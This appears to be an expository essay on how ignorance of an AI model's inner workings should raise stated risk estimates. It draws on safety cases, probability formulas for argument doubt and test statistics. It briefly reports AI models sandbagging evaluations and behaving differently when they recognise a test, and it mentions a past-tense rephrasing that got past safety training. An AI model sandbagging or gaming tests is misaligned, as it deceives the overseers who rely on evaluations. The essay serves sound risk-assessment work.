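# How the opacity of an AI model should widen the uncertainty of a risk estimate

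## Risk estimates and what it means not to understand a model

AI developers and the regulators who oversee them estimate how likely a model is to cause serious harm. They do this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, even though nobody can fully explain how such a model turns an input into an output. They have to decide how that ignorance should affect the estimate. They could leave the estimate unchanged because the tests went well, or assume a higher risk because the explanation is missing. This decision draws on probability theory, the statistics of testing, and the practice of fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to vouch for systems before seeing all the ways they can fail.

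### What a risk estimate contains

In 1983 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, defined risk as the probability that a particular adverse event occurs in a stated period or results from a particular challenge. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, call this the classic definition and compare it with the one in the European Union's AI Act, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Under either definition, "this model is dangerous" is too vague to be a risk estimate. A risk estimate is a stated probability or rating of a specified harm from a model in a specified use, with bounds.

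*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how precisely a risk estimate should be specified. In its sketch, a model poses unacceptable risk if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The sketch also specifies how the model is used. Anyone with a free online account can access it, and a second AI system flags suspected misuse to staff. Without that monitoring, the same model would need a new estimate.

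The bounds on a risk estimate give information that the central figure does not. Suppose an estimator puts the chance of a certain harm at one in a million, and says with 95% confidence that it is no higher than one in 50,000. The second number is the upper bound. A regulator who tolerates a risk of one in 100,000 would approve the model based on the central figure but refuse it based on the upper bound. Much of the argument about opacity is about how high that upper bound should be.

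An estimator can be unsure what will happen because of chance variation, or because of a lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six, and no amount of study tells the player what the next roll will be. If the die comes from a joke shop that sells both fair and loaded dice, the player doesn't know the odds either. The player could reduce this epistemic uncertainty by rolling the die several hundred times and counting the sixes, or by cutting it open to look for a weight. Testing an AI model is like rolling the die, and studying its mechanism is like cutting the die open, except that nobody yet knows reliably what the equivalent of a loaded die's weight would look like.

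Some epistemic uncertainty cannot be quantified. Zanotti and colleagues describe situations of "severe uncertainty", in which people can foresee an outcome but have no sound basis for giving it a probability. Their example is a model that writes computer code. It is easy to foresee someone tricking it into producing malicious software, but hard to say how likely that is before millions of people have used it. Whoever decides whether to release the model still gives this ignorance some weight, at least implicitly, even though any number put on it may be falsely precise.

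### What opacity is

A model is opaque, in the sense that matters for a risk estimate, when we don't know how its internal computation produces its behaviour, even with full access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). People often use the term "black box" both for this and for two other problems that are easier to fix.

Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity, and a court order can end it. The law professor Ignacio Cofone describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the tool, until a federal court ordered it to hand over internal documents in March 2026. A user's lack of expertise is also a separate problem. A patient or a patient's lawyer may be unable to follow a statistical model that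 a trained person could follow easily, and an expert witness can help with that. Neither a court order nor an expert witness resolves opacity itself. Cofone writes in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that even the engineers who built the most complex systems often cannot explain exactly why one input led to one output.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that public debate often overstates technical opacity, because a developer can disclose a great deal about even an inscrutable system, including its training data and error rates. Their argument is persuasive for the decisions they have in mind. According to the lawsuit over nH Predict, roughly nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and a regulator with that figure can tell that something is wrong without knowing how the tool works. But error rates help only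 where errors are common enough to count. For a harm that may happen once in many millions of uses, or has never happened, the developer has no such record to disclose, so ignorance of the mechanism matters more.

A neural network is opaque even to its developers because they do not write its rules, as programmers do in ordinary software. They write a training procedure, which makes a vast number of small adjustments to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs score well on some objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody chooses what any one weight is for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts guided, identify two obstacles to understanding the result. Current models have billions or trillions of weights, and they spread information across many neurons, the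 small computing units of the network, so researchers struggle to isolate the parts responsible for a given behaviour. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a person competent to understand such a machine in principle may fail in practice simply because there are too many connections to examine.

Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate its response to a given input and inspect every multiplication along the way. They still do not understand the model, because they have no description, shorter than the calculation itself, that would let them predict its response to inputs they have not run.

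### Looking inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour through the computations inside it. Researchers study the network's activations, which are the numbers its neurons produce while the network processes an input. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name, such as a city or a flattering tone. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable piece of the computation. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from the activations, such as whether the model is processing a harmful request. Steering means deliberately changing the activations to see how the output changes.

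A probe can succeed because the activations merely correlate with the property, while the model computes its answer in some other way. Steering tests whether a feature causes a behaviour, because if it does, changing the feature should change the behaviour predictably. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes steering as valuable for this reason but fragile, since its effects depend heavily on the layer, the steering strength, the prompts and the type of network, and it can cause unintended changes elsewhere.

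Researchers disagree about how much of a large model they now understand. For several years many of them accepted superposition, the hypothesis, as defined in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. If that is right, single neurons are poor units to study, and researchers must first train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately in the open language model Qwen3-32B and estimated that about 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns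 that the percentages depend on the threshold for "one thing". A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, relays a much lower figure from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. The two positions need not be as far apart as the numbers, because Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons that have a describable job, while Hilton's covers all of a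 model's inner workings, including how the neurons combine. The combinations matter most for a risk estimate, because a model can produce a harmful answer through many neurons that each do something a researcher could name.

### Safety cases

A risk estimate needs an argument to support it. In several industries, the standard form is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective (such as keeping a risk below some threshold), the arguments that the system meets the objective, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

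Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had assured safety by following fixed design rules. Critics thought the rules let companies comply without thinking through how their own plant might fail. Critics of safety cases say that a good one is very hard to write or review and that a bad one creates false confidence. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

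Safety cases make the reasoning explicit, so a reviewer can see which step depends on understanding the model. The simplest argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the "inability argument", is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe because it lacks the skills. The evidence is that it failed when testers asked it to perform dangerous tasks. The argument assumes that the tests brought out everything the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse on evaluations than in other settings, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging. A reviewer who knew how the model produced its failing answers could tell whether it lacked the skill or didn't use it, but the scores alone don't show which.

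### From tests to use

Nearly all evidence from testing has the same gap, because deployment brings inputs that the tests did not cover. Bengio and colleagues collect cases in which the difference mattered. In one, researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. In another, models trained further to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Models have also become more likely to recognise that they are being tested, and to behave differently when they do. Bengio and colleagues conclude that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low.

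In most engineering, a theory of the mechanism justifies extending test results to conditions that weren't tested. An engineer who loads a steel beam with five different weights will trust it at the weights in between, because the mechanics of steel gives a reason to expect no surprise there. Understanding the mechanism can also expose a fault that tests miss. A booking program that miscalculates only on 29 February will pass any number of tests run with dates in March, but a programmer who reads the source code may find the faulty line in minutes. Elhage and colleagues, in a 2021 paper on language models, compared mechanistic interpretability to reconstructing readable source code from a finished program. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) cites that paper for the original motive behind this work, which was that models do new things in situations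 outside their training data, and an explanation of the mechanism might reveal a problem before it appears in use.

Without such a theory, the estimator assumes that untested inputs are like the tested ones. This assumption often has little support, but sometimes the support is good, especially when the tests are a fair sample of what users will ask and the model behaves the same way in testing and in use.

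Suppose a model has passed 10,000 tests without a serious failure, meaning an answer that leads someone to take a fatal dose of a medicine. Its developer is about to release it, and people will use it 100 million times. A fault that causes a serious failure once in a million uses would probably not appear in the tests, but it would then cause about a hundred failures after release. Two estimators have this same test record, but only the second also has a well-supported account of how the model arrives at its answers about doses, which gives a reason to expect the untested questions to go the way the tested ones did. It seems natural that the first estimator should state a higher upper bound on the risk than the second.

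An opacity penalty is any rule that makes a risk estimate less favourable because nobody understands the model's mechanism. It might raise the upper bound, lower a rating or add a fixed safety margin. Its size needs a justification, since an arbitrary penalty could lead a regulator to block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. The rule also needs to specify what counts towards reducing the penalty, because a probe, a labelled neuron and a tested circuit explain very different amounts. A penalty would also change what developers do, because a company that can lower its stated risk by presenting an explanation of its model gains from any explanation that convinces the reviewer, including a false one.

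## Probability theory: how doubt about an argument changes the number

Estimators can use probability theory to calculate how much more risk to state when the mechanism is unknown. The method comes from a dispute about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists published calculations to show that it would not. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked in *Probing the Improbable* how far to rely on such a calculation when it might contain a mistake.

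### The formula

Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Its authors are fallible, so what they have estimated is the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Either X happens and the argument is sound, or X happens and the argument is unsound. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up. The probability of each case is the probability that the argument is in that state, multiplied by the probability of X given that state:

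P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader has to supply P(not A), the probability that the argument is unsound, and P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

Ord and colleagues consider an argument that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the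 argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main safety analysis of black holes at the LHC, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is even a one in a billion chance that the physics is flawed, it makes no practical difference whether the figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

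### Where opacity enters

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general background knowledge, such as Newtonian mechanics. The model applies the theory to the case, for instance by settling which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculations turn the model into a number. The argument is sound only if all of these hold up:

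P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

Each kind of failure has happened before. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model of the reactions left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory left out radioactivity, a heat source nobody had yet discovered.

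Opacity mainly creates doubt about the theory behind an estimate. Someone assessing a large language model has less theory to work with than Kelvin had, and must instead assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) want decision makers to show that they understand the system, as well as having a safety argument for it.

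The assessor does not need a complete theory of the model. Ord and colleagues count a theory as adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the question requires, which is why Newtonian mechanics is adequate for asteroids but not for electrons. A theory that reliably predicted a language model's answers about medicine doses would be adequate for estimating the risk of a fatal dose, even if the rest of the model remained unexplained.

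Opacity also makes P(X | not A) harder to estimate, because an assessor who doesn't know how a model produces its safe answers has little basis for saying what it would do if the safety argument were wrong. By contrast, an engineer who knows how a valve works can list the ways it might stick and say how bad each would be.

### A worked AI case

Suppose a developer claims a 1 in a million chance that a model will cause a specified catastrophe in its first year of use. A reviewer gives the developer's argument a 5% chance of being unsound, and thinks the chance of the catastrophe would then be 1%. The overall risk is

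0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

That is about 5 in 10,000, or 500 times the claimed figure. The table shows how the result changes when the developer improves one input at a time.

| Change | Claimed risk | Argument doubt | Risk if the argument fails | Overall risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 5% | 1% | 5.01 |
| Claim a thousand times lower | 1 in a billion | 5% | 1% | 5.00 |
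| Doubt halved | 1 in a million | 2.5% | 1% | 2.51 |
| Risk on failure cut tenfold | 1 in a million | 5% | 0.1% | 0.51 |

Lowering the claimed figure from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the overall risk by about 0.2%, while halving the doubt about the argument nearly halves the overall risk. Reducing the risk if the argument fails works equally well. A developer can sometimes do that without understanding the model any better, for example by restricting what the model has access to.

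A doubt of 5% may be generous to the developer. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, gives the rule that the doubt about a claim is at most the sum of the doubts about its supporting claims. An argument with ten supporting claims, each with 0.5% doubt, could therefore carry up to 5% doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied calculations of this kind to a fragment of a safety case and found that confidence falls quickly. If the target is 95% confidence and one supporting claim is at 95%, every other claim has to be certain. The paper adds that even 95% could easily be too low when the stakes are high.

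The formula also gives an opacity penalty, so the reviewer doesn't need to choose a fixed multiplier for ignorance. If understanding the mechanism would reduce the reviewer's doubt from 5% to 2%, the overall risk would fall from about 5 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. The penalty for not understanding the mechanism is therefore about 3 in 10,000. But an explanation of the mechanism is also an argument that may be mistaken, so a reviewer who has 50% confidence in it should remove only about half of the penalty.

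Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, because a conclusion supported by two of them fails only if both fail. The LHC's defenders did this by arguing that any black hole would evaporate, and that even if it did not, dense stars have survived ages of bombardment by cosmic rays, which rules out the dangerous kinds. Two independent arguments with a doubt of 5% each leave a 0.25% chance that both are unsound. But if both assume that an AI model will behave in use as it did in tests, both can fail because that assumption is wrong, and the doubt stays near 5%. Assessors of an opaque model will often find that their arguments share such an assumption, since they have little else to use in place of a theory.

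### Assuming the worst when the claim is wrong

The risk if the argument fails is usually the hardest number to estimate. Researchers in software reliability have avoided estimating it by assuming that it is 100%.

In the early 1990s, Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, whose main protection system ran on software. The original requirement was that this system fail no more than 1 in 10,000 times the plant needed it. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure, and regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000 after reviewing the plant's other safeguards. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem by working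 out when such reasoning is justified.

Suppose an expert has a confidence of 1 − x that a system's failure probability is below y, and will say nothing more. Many distributions of belief fit that statement. The most pessimistic one puts all the belief below y exactly at y, and all the remaining belief at 1, meaning that the system always fails. The average failure probability is then

y × (1 − x) + 1 × x = x + y − xy

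and no distribution that fits the expert's statement can have a higher average. This is a ceiling on the expected failure probability, which the expert can safely use as if it were the true one.

Under this rule, an expert who wants to claim a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a belief that it is 1 in 10,000 would need 99.91% confidence in that belief. The ceiling can never be lower than the doubt x, however small y is. In the AI case, if the reviewer had 95% confidence in the one in a million claim and no further opinion, the ceiling would be about 5%, a hundred times the earlier answer. Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative for practical use before a system has an operating record, though failure-free operation lowers it.

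In the bound, x is the probability that the claimed figure is wrong. This differs from the probability that the argument is unsound, because an unsound argument can have a true conclusion. The safety report for an earlier American collider, the RHIC, contained a flaw that went unnoticed for the machine's first five years. The analysis did not allow for the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. According to *Probing the Improbable*, the original analysis put the risk of one feared disaster below 2 in a billion per year, and the researchers who corrected the flaw arrived at less than one in a trillion. A reviewer who finds an error in a safety case therefore has a reason to raise the estimate, but not to treat the disaster as likely.

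The two-page position paper *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces the assumption of certain failure with a worst case the assessor finds believable. Suppose an aircraft's maker claims a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per flight, and the assessor is 99% confident in that figure and sure that the true one is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The expected risk is then at most about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which careful safety assessments were badly wrong, and they complain that engineers know about this uncertainty but hardly ever include it in the stated risk.

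They also recommend fallback claims, which limit how much the estimate rises if the main claim is false. In the AI case, suppose that if the one in a million claim is false, the reviewer is 80% confident in a weaker claim of 1 in 10,000, and uses 1% only if that is false too. The ceiling on the expected risk is then about 1 in 10,000, compared with 5 in 10,000 without the fallback. Partial knowledge of a mechanism may support a modest fallback claim about how badly a model can fail, even where it cannot support the main claim.

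### When wider bounds matter

So far, doubt has raised the average. The formula does not imply the looser claim, which people often make, that ignorance should widen the bounds around an estimate and that wider bounds count against a model. Suppose testers know that one model fails in exactly 1% of uses. A second model is equally likely to never fail or to fail in 2% of uses, and nobody knows which. The average failure rate is 1% for both, so the chance of failure on the next use is also 1% for both.

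Over 100 uses, the known model has about a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the uncertain model has only about a 43% chance. Both have one expected failure, but the uncertain model's failures are clustered. Half the time it has none, and otherwise it averages two. If a single failure is a disaster and further ones add no harm, the uncertain model is the safer choice. If harm grows faster than the number of failures, the known model can be safer, because its chance of four or more failures is about 1.8%, compared with 7.1% for the uncertain model.

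Howard (1988) explains in *Uncertainty about Probability* that the probability to use for a single event, with no chance to learn more first, is the mean of the possible values, whatever their spread. For a series of n trials, the probability of a given number of failures also depends on the spread and finer features of the distribution.

Some decision rules depend directly on the width of the uncertainty range. If a regulator requires an upper bound at 95% confidence of no more than 1.5%, the known model passes and the uncertain one fails, because its upper bound is 2%. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instead begins by comparing mean values with its risk guidelines when it judges changes to a reactor's licence (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018). Uncertainty about failure rates affects that comparison only through the means. According to the guide, analysts cannot treat doubt about the model,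 or about risks left out of it, as formally. They have to test alternative assumptions or argue that the omissions would not change the decision.

The width of the range also matters when the developer can learn more before deciding whether to release a model. Suppose each use brings 1 unit of benefit and each failure does 75 units of harm. Releasing either model gives an average gain of 0.25 per use. If the developer could first find out which kind the uncertain model is, and released it only if it never fails, the average gain would rise to 0.5. The same investigation would not raise the average gain for the known model. So the best response to a wide range may be to study the model before releasing it, and an opacity penalty that only shifts the estimate would not reflect this.

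Uncertainty about a shared failure rate also makes failures correlated. Suppose a company uses one copy of a model to check another, and the copies fail independently given their failure rate. Both fail on the same task 1 time in 10,000 with the known model and 2 times in 10,000 with the uncertain model, because if one copy is of the bad kind, so is the other. The NRC asks analysts to allow for this effect when several components in a reactor share an uncertain failure rate. For the same reason, one failure raises the probability of others. After the uncertain model's first failure, the chance of failure on the next use doubles to 2%, while for the known model it stays at 1%. Howard shows that the failure of one nuclear plant can likewise significantly raise the probability that people should assign to another plant's failure.

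### One probability or a range

Many people prefer known odds even when none of these considerations applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates this with the Ellsberg problem. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

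On the precise Bayesian view, such choices are a mistake, because a rational person has one probability for each event, and that probability already accounts for ignorance. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, argues that the distinction between ambiguity and ordinary risk is a matter of perception and that the theory of good decisions does not need it. A precise Bayesian can still distinguish a well-supported 50% from an ill-supported one, because new evidence would change the latter much more, but this is no reason to prefer a bet on the well-supported figure. On this view, opacity should count against a model only if it raises the average risk estimate or changes what the decision maker could learn or how failures cluster.

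Defenders of imprecise probability think that a single number can imply more knowledge than the evidence supports. They represent a person's belief by a set of probability functions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens to a committee with different opinions. A reviewer of an AI model might find any probability from 2% to 10% reasonable for the safety argument being flawed, and any risk of harm from 0.1% to 5% reasonable if it is. The overall risk then lies between about 2 in 100,000 and 5 in 1,000. The reviewer still needs a rule for acting on this range. If the rule is to use the upper end, ignorance that widens the range counts against the model even if the average stays the same.

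*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies such sets to AI regulation and compares them to a stress test, in which a financial position must be acceptable under every scenario in a plausible set. Using these sets protects only against ignorance of the probabilities. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that a rule can guard against that ignorance and still accept a known, severe risk because the outcome is good on average. The paper argues that safety needs caution about both unknown probabilities and known, severe risks.

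Judging by the worst case can lead someone to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet loses 10 if a coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and a second bet has the payoffs reversed. Someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias and judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both, although taking both guarantees a profit of 5. A regulator who applied a worst-case rule to one model at a time could make the same mistake.

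Evidence can also fail to narrow the range. Someone who starts with the full range from 0 to 100% for a hypothesis stays there after almost any evidence, so a regulator who treated opacity as total ignorance could never approve a model, whatever the developer found. Evidence can even widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose half the models in a batch have a defect, and a perfectly reliable instrument shows one colour for defective models and another for sound ones, but nobody has any idea whether green or red means a defect. The probability that a model is defective is 50% before the reading, but after a green light it could be anything from 0 to 100%. A finding about a model's internals whose meaning is unclear could widen a risk estimate in the same way.

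Reliability engineers avoid starting from total ignorance, which evidence could not change, by starting with a range of probabilities that evidence can change. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies components that fail together. The analyst decides how much evidence should halve the upper probability of a joint failure, which in the paper's example is ten failures of single components. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) connects the precise and imprecise views. It takes the worst case over all the starting beliefs that fit what an assessor is willing to state. As the assessor states more, the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

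The choice between these views matters less for the harms that worry AI regulators most, where the claimed risk is very small. A risk cannot be below zero, so a claim of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, but it can be too low by much more. Ignorance therefore widens the range almost entirely upwards and raises the average. The two views give different results when the claimed risk is moderate and could be wrong in either direction.

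### Whether extra doubt could lower the risk

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument shows only that a report understates its uncertainty, which could just as well mean the catastrophe is less likely. They accept this as a general point. Doubt about the argument moves the estimate towards P(X | not A), so it raises the estimate only if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is unsound than when it is sound. If the argument puts the probability at one in a billion, almost any value of P(X | not A) is higher.

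When the claimed risk is moderate, doubt about the argument can leave the estimate unchanged or even lower it. Suppose testers find that a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of a certain kind of request. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the test is faulty, and that the true rate would be 1% if it were. The reviewer's estimate is then 9.55%. An opacity penalty should therefore raise risk estimates most for claims of extreme safety and hardly at all for risks that are already large and well measured, rather than raise every estimate by the same factor.

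### Whether the doubt terms are only guesses

A more damaging objection is that nobody knows how likely the argument is to fail or how high the risk would be if it did, so a reviewer can get any answer by choosing these values. In the example above, the top of the range is more than 200 times the bottom.

There is some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of them if all papers received the scrutiny that top journals get. Only serious and noticeable flaws lead to retraction, so the true rate of flawed arguments is probably higher. In samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The RHIC analysis needed around 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at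 each would give a total chance of error of about 0.3%, far more than the risk it reported. None of these figures comes from AI safety cases. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call for companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly, which would supply better figures.

A reviewer can also start with a tolerable level of risk and solve the formula for one of the other terms. Ord and colleagues did this for the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the doubt about the safety argument was as low as 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flawed argument had to be below 0.15%. They argued that anyone who relied on the safety report needed a reason to believe the risk was that low, though they did not claim to know its true value. For an AI model with a tolerable risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 1% risk if the argument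 fails, the doubt has to be below 0.1%. The developer then has to justify that figure, so the reviewer does not need to come up with an estimate of the doubt.

Applying this method raises the estimate substantially even if the method is probably wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take reports at face value. The one in a billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million, because there is a 10% chance that the right answer is one in a million.

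Refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, complains that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to prevent quantification. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on AI catastrophes, where analysts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them, but usually express this through narrative rather than explicit probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough expert estimates are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is itself a choice, and that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to rely on.

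A remaining worry is that tiny doubts about enormous harms would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the expected losses cancel out. This reply does not apply to an AI model when testers have identified a plausible route to harm. It does imply that a reviewer should have a specific route in mind before assigning a substantial risk to the case in which the argument fails.

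The objection still largely applies to that last number. Retraction rates and counts of calculation errors give some idea of how often arguments fail, but no comparable record exists of what happens when the safety argument for a highly capable AI model fails. A regulator can use the formula to show that a claim of one in a million needs more support than a developer has offered, but not to determine whether the right figure is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

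## What testing can show about a model nobody understands

Developers can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate without understanding the model, if they run enough tests of the right kind. An explanation of how the model works helps a risk estimate only if it improves on what those tests already show.

### The rule of three

The calculation assumes representative testing, which means that testers draw inputs as they will occur in use and that the model behaves in the tests as it would in use. Let p be the unknown probability that the model fails on any one input. If the tests are independent, the probability that the model passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

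(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The model that answers questions about medicine doses passed all 10,000 tests, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that bound allows up to 30,000 serious failures. To lower it to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and someone would have to mark every answer correctly. If the marker overlooks a fifth of the failures, 10,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 8,000 correctly marked ones.

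"95% confidence" describes how hard the tests would be for an unreliable system to pass, not the probability that this particular system is reliable, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). If 99 models in 100 fail once in 1,000 uses and the hundredth never fails, someone might pick a model at random and see it pass 4,000 tests. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of 7.5 in 10,000 on its failure rate. Yet there is still about a 64% chance that the model fails once in 1,000 uses, because nearly all the models it was picked from do.

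### Very low failure rates

Two papers argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. The usual example was civil aircraft, where the requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They then consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failing. At any point, the observer should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer must already have watched it run for a billion hours without failing, which is more than 100,000 years.

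*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, reaches the same conclusion with classical statistics. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, testers with one copy would wait over a million years on average to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. The paper allows an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested much faster. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same test would take about 16 months.

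Language models have some of the same advantage, because a developer can run thousands of copies side by side. Looking back at their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has extended what testing can show, and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. They add that with so many tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test set-up and the method of judging the outputs can be trusted. That doubt applies to language models, whose outputs are often judged by another language model.

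Finding and fixing failures doesn't remove the limit. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing tends to expose the frequent faults first, so later fixes remove rarer faults and improve the system less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures gives confidence that it hasn't. This is a serious problem for a developer who retrains a model after a failed test, because retraining can change the model's behaviour anywhere. Strictly speaking, the count of passed tests then starts again from zero.

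### Combining tests with prior confidence

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who wants assurance of very high reliability must start with a strong belief in it, and that this belief needs a scientific foundation. Such a belief is hard to express as a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed, lets the assessor specify much less. The version in Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) requires only the probability P that the system is free of the fault in question and therefore never fails in that way.

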